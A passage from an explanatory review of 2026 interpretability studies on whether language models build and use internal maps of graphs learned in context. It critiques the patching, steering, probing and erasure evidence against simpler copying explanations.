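C is the number of bits needed to list the edges, at four bits per edge. The grid has 24 edges, so its C is 96 bits, and the ring has 16, so its C is 64. A positive λ means the model initially gives less weight to the more complex graph. The fitted λ was positive whether the two graphs shared their words or used different ones. Kowalyshyn and colleagues took this as a sign that the model infers structure, because they expected induction heads to accumulate word pairs the same way for any graph.

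Two graphs are too few to support this reading. The fit uses two free numbers, b₀ and λ, to explain two starting leanings. The estimate of λ is just the difference between the two leanings divided by 32, the difference in bits, so anything that makes the grid slower to learn could make the estimate positive. When the graphs shared their words, b₀ also reached −15, the lowest value the search allowed, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have distorted λ.

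Copying could favour the ring too. After a word has occurred ten times on a ring, each of its two neighbours has followed it about five times. A central word on the grid has four neighbours, so each has followed it only two or three times. If induction heads respond more strongly to pairs that recur, they will make confident predictions on the ring sooner.

In the other behavioural result, Llama needed a longer prompt to learn the grid when more of the prompt came from the ring. Kowalyshyn and colleagues call this competition between hypotheses and argue that copying can't explain it. But a prompt that is half ring has to be about twice as long as an all-grid prompt to show the same number of grid pairs. Their formula already allows for this by counting only the tokens expected from each graph. To be evidence of competition, the delay would have to be longer than this dilution alone would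 cause.

### Two layouts at once

The same study offers two pieces of evidence from Llama's vectors. The first is normalized Dirichlet energy, which rose from 0.785 in short contexts to 0.828 at 1,400 tokens. Kowalyshyn and colleagues write that the geometry and the improvement in behaviour "move together". But as they correctly state, lower energy means a better match to the graph, so this rise would mean a slightly worse match. The rise of 0.043 is smaller than the stated uncertainty of 0.076, so the safest conclusion is that the energy did not clearly change.

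Their version of the energy weights each word by its number of neighbours. On this scale, random vectors score about 1.07 on either graph. A single round of Arditi's neighbour mixing would give 0.40 on the ring, and a perfect ring of sixteen words scores 0.08. Llama's vectors are therefore somewhat closer to the graph than chance throughout, but far from an ideal layout. The ring becomes clearer in the first two components as the prompt grows, but in the full space most of the variation between words still does not follow it.

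The second piece of evidence is that both layouts appear, in different principal components, when the prompt contains equal amounts of each graph. Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that copying local pairs would produce one blended layout instead of two separable ones. The stronger part of their argument is that each graph remains recognizable. That the components are orthogonal is not a finding, because principal components are orthogonal by construction.

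A blend can have this property, however. Suppose previous-token heads add to each word an average of its neighbours, half from the grid and half from the ring. The grid half amplifies patterns that change smoothly across the grid. If the two arrangements are unrelated, the ring half has little consistent effect on those patterns, and the reverse holds for patterns that are smooth on the ring. By a rough calculation for the toy model, the smoothest patterns of each graph would have about twice the variance of an average pattern. PCA could then show the ring in some components and the grid in others, even though every vector came from the same mixing step. Both layouts can therefore be visible without the model representing two separate hypotheses.

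### Transplanting and steering the last vector

Kowalyshyn and colleagues also intervened on the vectors using activation patching. They made 200 pairs of prompts, one from the grid and one from the ring, that ended in the same word. For each pair, they ran the ring prompt but replaced the vector at its last position with the one from the grid prompt. Their score was the average logit of the word's neighbours on the grid minus the average for its neighbours on the ring. An effect of 0 means the patch didn't change the score, and 1 means it brought the score to the grid prompt's level.

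| Layer of the patch | Effect | Score for edges absent from the ring prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.598 | −2.8 |
| 26 | 0.860 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 0.987 | 2.0 |

The effect of 0.987 was measured at layer 30 of a 32-layer model, where almost all the processing is complete. The model computes its next-word prediction from the vector at the last position, so replacing that vector at layer 30 transfers a nearly finished answer. The effect would be close to 1 however the model had arrived at that answer. The effect of about 0.6 at layer 16 is more informative, because half of the network still has to run. It shows that information specific to the grid prompt has reached the last position by then, but that information could be a map, the identity of likely successors or something else.

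To rule out copying, the researchers separately examined grid edges that never appeared in the ring prompt. The patched model favoured even these held-out neighbours in the late layers. But the transplanted vector came from the grid prompt, where the model had seen those edges. A 1,400-token walk on this grid contains each ordered pair of neighbours about 29 times on average, so an induction circuit could have retrieved the right neighbours during that run and written them into the vector before the transplant. The score turns positive only by layer 26, which is consistent with the patch carrying a nearly finished prediction. Ruling out copying would require testing edges that are missing from both prompts.

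The steering experiment used one direction for every prompt. Kowalyshyn and colleagues averaged the last vectors of 1,000 grid prompts, subtracted the same average for 1,000 ring prompts, and added multiples of this difference to new ring prompts. Adding five times the difference moved the model's preference 45% of the way from ring to grid. A random vector of the same length moved it 2%, and a vector computed from shuffled labels had almost no effect. Subtracting the difference instead of adding it moved predictions the other way.

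These controls show that the direction carries information about the type of graph. The effect is modest. Adding the difference once, at its natural strength, moved the preference only 9% of the way. The direction may also reflect something simpler than a graph. If the words kept their places across the training prompts, it could favour the grid's central words, which occur more often in grid walks than in ring walks and are also the most common correct answers on the grid.

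Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that structure inference and induction circuits operate together, but their interventions are also consistent with copying alone. The interventions show that the last vector carries graph-dependent information that affects the output, which must be true in some form under any explanation of the task.

### Following the curve of the layout

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, also from May 2026, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested whether the shape of the layout matters, beyond the information at each word's position. They gave Llama-3.1-8B walks of 2,048 words on a five-by-five grid and a nine-by-nine cylinder. The walks never returned directly to the previous node. At layer 28, they averaged the last position's vector for each node and fitted a smooth curved sheet through these averages. They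 then replaced the last position's vector with points along a path from one node to another.

When the path followed the sheet, the model's predictions moved smoothly through the intermediate parts of the graph. Steering along one axis of the grid changed the predicted position on that axis and had little effect on the other. When the path was a straight line between the same two endpoints, predictions jumped from one end to the other. Distances along the sheet had a correlation of 0.99 with differences between the model's output probabilities, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances on the grid.

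Wurgaft and colleagues see this as causal evidence that the geometry of the vectors constrains behaviour. The experiment adds to Park and colleagues' test by showing that intermediate points can produce sensible predictions. But the researchers used the true graph coordinates to fit the sheet and made it pass exactly through every node's average, so a path along it visits the typical vectors of the intermediate words in the right order, while a straight line can miss them. Even if the model treated each word's vector as an entry in a lookup table, inserting those vectors in turn would produce predictions for one node after another.

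The intervention also changed far more than a flat layout. It replaced a 64-dimensional part of the vector, which can hold all 24 dimensions in which the averages of 25 words can differ. At layer 28, those differences include much of the model's prediction of the next word. The results are good evidence that the curved arrangement of the late vectors corresponds to an orderly arrangement of outputs, but they do not show whether earlier layers used a map to work out the answer.

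### What remains of the three positions

Two ablations fit poorly with the strong version of Park and colleagues' position, that models predict the next word mainly by using the layout. Llama loses much of its accuracy without its top induction heads, even though the grid remains. It keeps most of its accuracy without the three layout directions. Lepori and colleagues also found that a layout was not enough for good prediction, since their models formed one but still predicted next words poorly when the walk was in the user's message.

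The layout is not strictly a by-product, because moving or removing its directions changes the next word, which means later computation uses them. But the grid shape could still be a side effect of mixing, with later heads using the same directions only to identify words. In that case, the vectors and the copying heads would both affect the next word, but the model would never use the distance between two words on the graph.

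This possibility also makes the answer "both" ambiguous. It could mean that copying heads depend on vectors that happen to form a grid, or that Llama has a second method that uses the grid to infer valid moves. The spring experiments support the first meaning better. Only Hosseini and colleagues tested inference beyond observed pairs, using unseen transitions, and the words' similar meanings could also explain those results.

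Leaving one edge out of an ordinary grid of unrelated words would separate exact pair-copying from use of the layout. Suppose "milk" and "sand" are neighbours in the grid, but the walk never moves between them in either direction, while it covers every other edge many times. Exact pair-copying would give "sand" no support after "milk". A model that had filled in the regular grid should favour "sand" over other words that are equally far from "milk" along the observed edges. If removing the layout's directions then eliminated this preference but left predictions for observed pairs mostly intact, the layout would be affecting predictions in a way that copying can't.

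## February to September 2026: using the layout for a different task

Copying earlier word pairs is nearly enough to continue a random walk, so good next-word predictions are weak evidence that a model can use its layout as a map. Patching and steering experiments like those of Kowalyshyn and colleagues show that graph-specific information affects the next word. But a map should also help a model answer other questions, such as which word lies two steps below "apple". Lepori and colleagues asked language models questions like this in February 2026.

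They distinguish between encoding a representation and using it. A representation is deployable for a given prompt if it helps cause the model's response to that prompt. It is inert if researchers can decode it but the response does not depend on it. It is flexibly deployable if the model can also use it for prompts unlike the one that produced it. These terms are relative to a task, so the same layout could be deployable for predicting the next word but inert for answering a question about the word two steps away.

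*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies small transformers that process nested brackets. Three things can be decoded from their vectors: how deep the nesting is, how far apart brackets are in the nesting structure, and which open bracket has to close next. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, so the transformers made little use of them. Blocking attention to the bracket that has to close next made performance collapse.

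### The walk in the user's message

Instruction-tuned models read a prompt as a conversation, with special markers between the user's message and the model's reply. Researchers can write the beginning of the reply and let the model continue it. Lepori and colleagues presented walks in two places. In one condition, the user's message asked the model to continue a sequence, and the researchers began the reply with the walk. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to produce an answer marker followed by the next word.

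They tested the four models in which they had replicated the layout, with 1,000 assignments of words to places. For each model, graph and condition, they chose the context length at which the layout matched the graph best. The models reliably gave a valid next word when the walk was in their own reply but did poorly when it was in the user's message. The layout was no worse in the user's message, and using a context length of 1,500 throughout did not help.

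This result would be expected if the model mostly relies on copying. When the walk is in the reply, the last token is the current word, and an induction head can look for its earlier occurrences immediately. When the walk is in the user's message, the last token is the answer marker, which has occurred before only in the instructions. The model first has to retrieve the last word of the walk and then look up what followed it earlier. Lepori and colleagues attribute the failure to the delay before the model can use the layout, but a delay would also disrupt a copying circuit.

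### Adaptive world modeling

Their second task, adaptive world modeling, asks for something that no pair in the walk contains. The prompt begins with a walk and continues with example pairs that follow a hidden rule. On Park and colleagues' grid, the column under "apple" reads "bird", "car", "egg". If the rule is "two steps down", the prompt might give these six pairs:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
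| apple | car |
| bird | egg |
| house | plane |
| milk | opera |
| box | sun |
| rock | code |

It then gives "sand" as an input, and the correct output is "mango". The words are related only through the walk, so a model can make sense of the pairs only if it knows where the words are on the grid. The model must also infer the direction from the pairs, because a walk does not show which way is down.

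Lepori and colleagues used lines and square grids of 16 and 25 words. They tested a one-step rule and a two-step rule on each graph, and on the larger grid they also tested a rule that moves two steps down and one across. Most prompts had ten example pairs, but those for the two-step rule on the smaller grid had six because only eight such pairs exist.

One-step rules are easier to guess, because the walk shows that the input and output are neighbours. A model that picked one of the input's observed neighbours at random would be right 31% to 53% of the time, depending on the graph. It could do better by excluding words already used as outputs, because no two inputs share an output. The last column of the table gives the expected accuracy of that strategy with ten example pairs, calculated separately rather than taken from the paper.

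| Graph | Random observed neighbour | Random neighbour not yet used as an output |
|---|---|---|
| 16-word line | 53.3% | 84% |
| 25-word line | 52.1% | 72% |
| 4 × 4 grid | 33.3% | 59% |
| 5 × 5 grid | 31.2% | 46% |

All four models did poorly across the graphs and rules. Lepori and colleagues single out performance on the four-by-four grid as nontrivial. The models reached about 40% there on both the one-step and the two-step rule. For the one-step rule, that score is only slightly above what the simple guess would get and well below what the better guess would get.

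Even for the two-step rule, 40% accuracy does not prove that the model used the grid. The six pairs above use twelve different words and "sand" is the thirteenth, which leaves only "mango", "math" and "phone". A model that avoided the words already in the examples and guessed among these three would be right a third of the time. A model that also used the graph would choose "mango", because "math" is next to "sand" and "phone" is three steps away.

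### Possible causes of the failure

Lepori and colleagues tested whether the models would still fail to work out the rule if they were given the layout directly. They replaced the walk with a list of every word's coordinates on the grid. Accuracy varied between models but was typically much higher, and some models exceeded 75% on the four-by-four grid with one-step and two-step rules. Difficulty with the rule therefore can't fully explain the original failure.

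Lepori and colleagues also measured the layout separately in the walk and in the example pairs. For the words that appeared in both places, they calculated the normalized Dirichlet energy of each set of vectors and took the ratio. The vectors in the example pairs matched the graph less well. They concluded that the model does not carry the layout over into the part of the prompt where it would be useful.

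Two other factors may contribute to this gap. First, a word occurs only once or twice in the example pairs, compared with about three times on average in the last 50 tokens of a walk on the smaller grid. Averages over fewer vectors are noisier, which moves the normalized energy towards its chance level. Second, the token before each word in the pairs is part of a label such as "Input:", so previous-token heads have no graph neighbour to mix in. If these heads build the layout, it should be weaker in the pairs.

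Lepori and colleagues repeated the task with longer walks, using a context length of 1,500, on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3, and its accuracy did not improve. They did not retest the smaller models, where this check would have mattered more. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3 had its best layout on the 25-word grid at only 100 tokens, and a walk that short usually misses some of the grid's 40 edges.

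The models might also have failed to connect the pairs to the walk. Lepori and colleagues therefore tried prompts with three rounds before the final question. Each round had a 500-word walk and three example pairs, and the 25 words kept the same places on the grid throughout, but accuracy remained poor.

Models do better when the prompt states a structure outright. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) gave models an explicit new order for the days of the week and asked which day comes a certain number of steps after another. Gemma-4-31B answered every one-step question correctly. On questions of one to six steps, it was right 57% of the time when it had to answer immediately and 100% of the time when prompted to work through the order one step at a time. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 44% and 99%, respectively.

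David and Fomin also tested whether the layout has a causal role. They overwrote the vector for the day in the question with another day's vector, and in Gemma-4-31B the answer always became the other day's successor in the stated order. When the prompt used the normal order, the same intervention produced the normal successor. Only the larger models showed this pattern cleanly. They take this as proof that the model uses a map built from the prompt instead of a stored one. However, the stated order places each day next to its successor in the text, so an attention head that matches the day and copies the one after it could also produce the answer. Overwriting the day would then change which day the head matches. Copying one pair at a time would also explain why multi-step questions are hard without written reasoning.

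### Reasoning models from 2025

Lepori and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all released in 2025, on adaptive world modeling. These models write out long reasoning before they answer, so they could in principle reconstruct the graph in text without relying on the layout in their vectors. The prompts contained walks of 1,500 tokens for the grids and 1,500 pairs of neighbours for the lines.

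Several of these models did much better than the open ones on lines, with both one-step and two-step rules, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. A line is easier to reconstruct in writing because each word has at most two neighbours and at most two words two steps away. The word in the middle of a five-by-five grid has eight words two steps away, and the model has to work out which of them is in the right direction.

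The two Gemini models reached ceiling accuracy when the prompt listed the coordinates, so they could apply the rule. Lepori and colleagues also asked them to describe the structure behind 1,000 walks on the two grid sizes. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the descriptions and accepted any that mentioned a grid of the right size, even if it put the words in the wrong places. Both models did well but not perfectly. Hints about the grid's size and the rule raised accuracy on the main task, but not to 100%. Recognizing that a walk comes from a four-by-four grid is evidently easier than placing all sixteen words correctly.

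Written reasoning did not always help. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes became considerably more accurate with reasoning switched off, especially at predicting the next word on lines. Lepori and colleagues speculate that without written reasoning, Flash had to rely on its internal vectors, which may have been more accurate than a faulty chain of reasoning. However, limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning often lowered its accuracy on both tasks.

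These results don't establish what reasoning models could do by late 2026. Researchers have since tested newer models on a version of the task, but allowed them little or no reasoning, so their scores can't be used to update these results.

### Complete demonstrations

In September 2026, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues reported in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* that the same kind of task becomes much easier if the prompt first includes solved demonstrations. The researchers included Core Francisco Park, the first author of the original graph-tracing paper. Each demonstration is a complete puzzle with its own walk, example pairs, final question and answer. Each one also assigns words to places anew, so a model can't copy an answer from one puzzle to the next and can learn only what kind of puzzle this is.

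They used the two-step rule on five graphs: three rectangular grids, a grid with added diagonals, and a torus, which is a grid whose opposite edges join. The words were names of fruits and a few vegetables. They left out any question whose answer stood exactly two positions before or after the question word in the walk, so a model could not succeed by copying at that distance. They kept the final puzzle the same while increasing the number of demonstrations from 0 to 32.

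Demonstrations raised accuracy in all nine models, which came from seven families. As demonstrations accumulated, the accuracy of three Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters rose on every graph and then levelled off. It also rose when all the demonstrations came from different types of graph than the final puzzle. GPT-6.1-Terra, one of three closed models, exceeded 80% with 32 demonstrations, even with reasoning turned off and its answer limited to 16 tokens.

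The Qwen3 models' accuracy depended on both the walks and the example pairs in the demonstrations. Accuracy was substantially lower when the demonstrations contained example pairs without walks, lower again when the outputs were random words, and lowest when the demonstrations contained only walks.

### Gains from elimination

A model can also learn a shortcut from demonstrations. On the four-by-four grid, the answer to every solved puzzle is a word that has not yet appeared in the example pairs. A model that learns this can narrow sixteen candidates to three without using the graph.

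Matsutani and colleagues tested for the shortcut by shuffling the words of the final walk, which removes the information about neighbours but keeps the words. The Qwen3 models were almost as accurate as before, which means that much of their improvement did not come from the graph. The three closed models did clearly worse with a shuffled walk, so they must have used its order.

Matsutani and colleagues also split accuracy on two of the graphs into the share of answers that fell among the three remaining words and the share of those answers that were correct. Demonstrations raised the first share, as expected from elimination. They also raised the second, slightly for Llama-3.2-3B and by a large amount for the closed models, and it was above the 33% expected from guessing. The researchers conclude that elimination accounts for a large part of the gains but not all of them.

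The closed models give the best behavioural evidence that a model can use a graph learned from a prompt for a different task. GPT-6.1-Terra's accuracy is far higher than elimination alone would allow, and it had almost no room to work out the answer in writing. But outsiders can't inspect its vectors, so nobody has tested whether it uses a layout. It might instead combine two lookups, finding in one part of the walk that "sun" is next to "sand" and in another that "mango" is next to "sun".

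### Probing the layout

For six models with open weights, Matsutani and colleagues could compare the vectors with and without demonstrations. They used a linear probe, a simple function trained to read information from a model's vectors while the model itself stays fixed. Their probe maps the mean vector of each word in the final walk to a point z with two coordinates (four for the torus). It then estimates the probability that words u and v are neighbours as

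p = σ(β − ‖z_u − z_v‖²),

where σ is the logistic function and β is a number fitted in training. If β is 2, a pair whose points have a squared distance of 1 gets a probability of 0.73, and a pair with a squared distance of 4 gets 0.12.

The probe learned from 500 puzzles with different word assignments, so it can't memorize where a word belongs. Its score, the AUROC, is the chance that it ranks a random pair of neighbours above a random pair of words that are not neighbours, so guessing gives 0.5. In layer 20 of the smallest Qwen3 model, on the four-by-four grid, the probe scored 0.78 without demonstrations and 0.76 with sixteen. The normalized energy of the walk's vectors also barely changed. Demonstrations improve the answers without improving the layout, which supports the distinction between encoding the layout and using it.

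A score of 0.78 indicates a fairly weak layout. The probe also only has to recognize neighbours, so one round of neighbour mixing could raise its score above chance even if the model has no map of the whole grid.

Demonstrations did change which directions in the vector space contain the layout. A probe trained without demonstrations worked less well on vectors from prompts with sixteen demonstrations. In the last layer, its score fell to 0.66, compared with 0.74 for a probe trained on such prompts. Matsutani and colleagues also measured the overlap between the planes used by the two probes, from 0 for planes at right angles to 1 for identical planes. The overlap was 0.19 in the last layer, while the planes for 16 and 32 demonstrations had an overlap of 0.88. The distances between words hardly changed, so the layout kept its shape.

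The paper also reports that demonstrations shift the average vector in a direction nearly at right angles to the layout's plane. This is weak evidence, because in a space of 2,560 dimensions almost any direction is nearly at right angles to a given plane. The overlap and the transfer of probes between prompts are better evidence, and the researchers say they do not base their interpretation on the angle alone.

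Two measurements suggest why the model might then use the layout more. With demonstrations, the last position of the prompt attends more to the walk and less to the example pairs. The words in the example pairs also match the graph better, which narrows the gap that Lepori and colleagues found. Previous-token heads alone can't explain the better match, because the label before each word is the same with or without demonstrations.

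### Erasing it

To test whether the answers depend on the layout, Matsutani and colleagues erased it. At the output of every layer, they took the vectors of the words in the final walk and removed the differences between words along the probe's directions. One pass left much of the information in place, so they trained a new probe on the altered vectors and repeated the procedure, up to 20 times.

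The random control changed as many directions as erasure did, all at right angles to the layout's, and moved each word's vector the same distance. This is stricter than jackransome's control, which removed random directions that contained almost none of the vectors' variation. But the control still differs from erasure, which makes the words more alike along directions in which they normally differ. The control instead pushes the vectors unusually far along directions in which they normally vary little.

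Matsutani and colleagues measured how much each intervention reduced the log probability of the correct answer in three Qwen3 models on each of five graphs. The table shows three of these fifteen cases, converted to percentage falls in probability. A negative number means the probability rose.

| Model and graph | Layout erased, no demonstrations | Random control, no demonstrations | Layout erased, 16 demonstrations | Random control, 16 demonstrations |
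|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 4 × 4 grid | 11% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Qwen3-8B, 5 × 5 grid | 7% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-14B, 3 × 5 grid | −2% | 7% | 8% | 2% |

Relative to the control, erasure did more damage with demonstrations than without them in all fifteen cases, and the difference was statistically significant in twelve. Matsutani and colleagues take this as causal evidence that demonstrations make the model rely more, but still only partly, on the layout.

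The absolute figures support a weaker claim. Erasing the layout did more damage with demonstrations than without them in only eight of the fifteen cases. The random control did less damage with demonstrations in all fifteen, perhaps because they make the model more robust to disturbances in general. In the first row of the table, the damage from erasure barely changes, so the relative increase comes entirely from the control doing less damage. The third row shows the hoped-for pattern, in which erasure is harmless until the model has learned the task. With demonstrations, erasure does more damage for all five graphs in the 14-billion-parameter model, but for only one in the 8-billion-parameter model.

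The erasure was incomplete, so small effects don't imply that the layout is unimportant. After 20 rounds, a new probe in layer 20 of the smallest model still scored about 0.7. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the layout from that of other useful information in the same directions, because the control used random directions rather than ones that matter for the task in other ways.

### What "inert" can still mean

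The experiments differ in more than the demonstrations.

| | Lepori and colleagues | Matsutani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each walk | 100 to 1,550, set by the best layout | 48 to 80 words |
| Main open models | Instruction-tuned Gemma-3, OLMo-2 | Qwen3 base models |
| Words | Unrelated common words | Fruits and vegetables |
| Solved puzzles before the question | None, or three partial rounds with the same word places | Up to 32, each with new word places |

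Because the later result comes from shorter walks, it is limited evidence about the clear grids in Llama's vectors, which took hundreds of words to form. Even a 64-word walk that covered a five-by-five grid evenly would miss about a fifth of its edges, so some questions would have no certain answer. Demonstrations might help more when the layout is weak and incomplete than when it is sharp, or the reverse. Base models are also not trained to follow instructions, so they may need demonstrations to recognize a task that an instruction-tuned model would identify from a sentence. Running both kinds of model on long walks with complete demonstrations would separate these effects.

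Lepori and colleagues called the layouts "largely inert", and that description still fits adaptive world modeling without demonstrations. They inferred this from low accuracy, but accuracy could be low either because the model ignores the layout or because it uses it badly. The erasure experiment is a more direct test, at least for shorter walks. Without demonstrations, erasing the layout did less damage than the random control in fourteen of the fifteen cases.

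The closed models' results show that a model can use what it has learned about a graph for more than predicting the next word, so "inert" can no longer mean that it can't. It is less certain that demonstrations let a model use the layout itself for another task, because that evidence comes from small models whose gains were mostly due to elimination and whose answers depended only slightly on the erased directions.

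### Puzzles, websites and Othello

Matsutani and colleagues also tried complete demonstrations on four established benchmarks, and accuracy rose on all of them. Two were ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, in which a model infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The models rarely solved a whole puzzle, so the researchers scored the share of correct cells, allowing two attempts. Copying the input grid would already score 51% on ARC-AGI-1 and 57% on ARC-AGI-2.

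On Mind2Web, the models had to choose the next action on websites that were not in the demonstrations, and the score was the average share of correct steps per task. In Othello, they read a list of moves without being told the game and had to give a legal next move. Choosing an empty square at random would produce a legal move 41% of the time.

In each case, the model can also learn the answer format and the kind of task from a demonstration. Matsutani and colleagues did not probe or erase any representation on these benchmarks, so the gains are evidence that complete demonstrations help, but not that they do so by making an internal map available.
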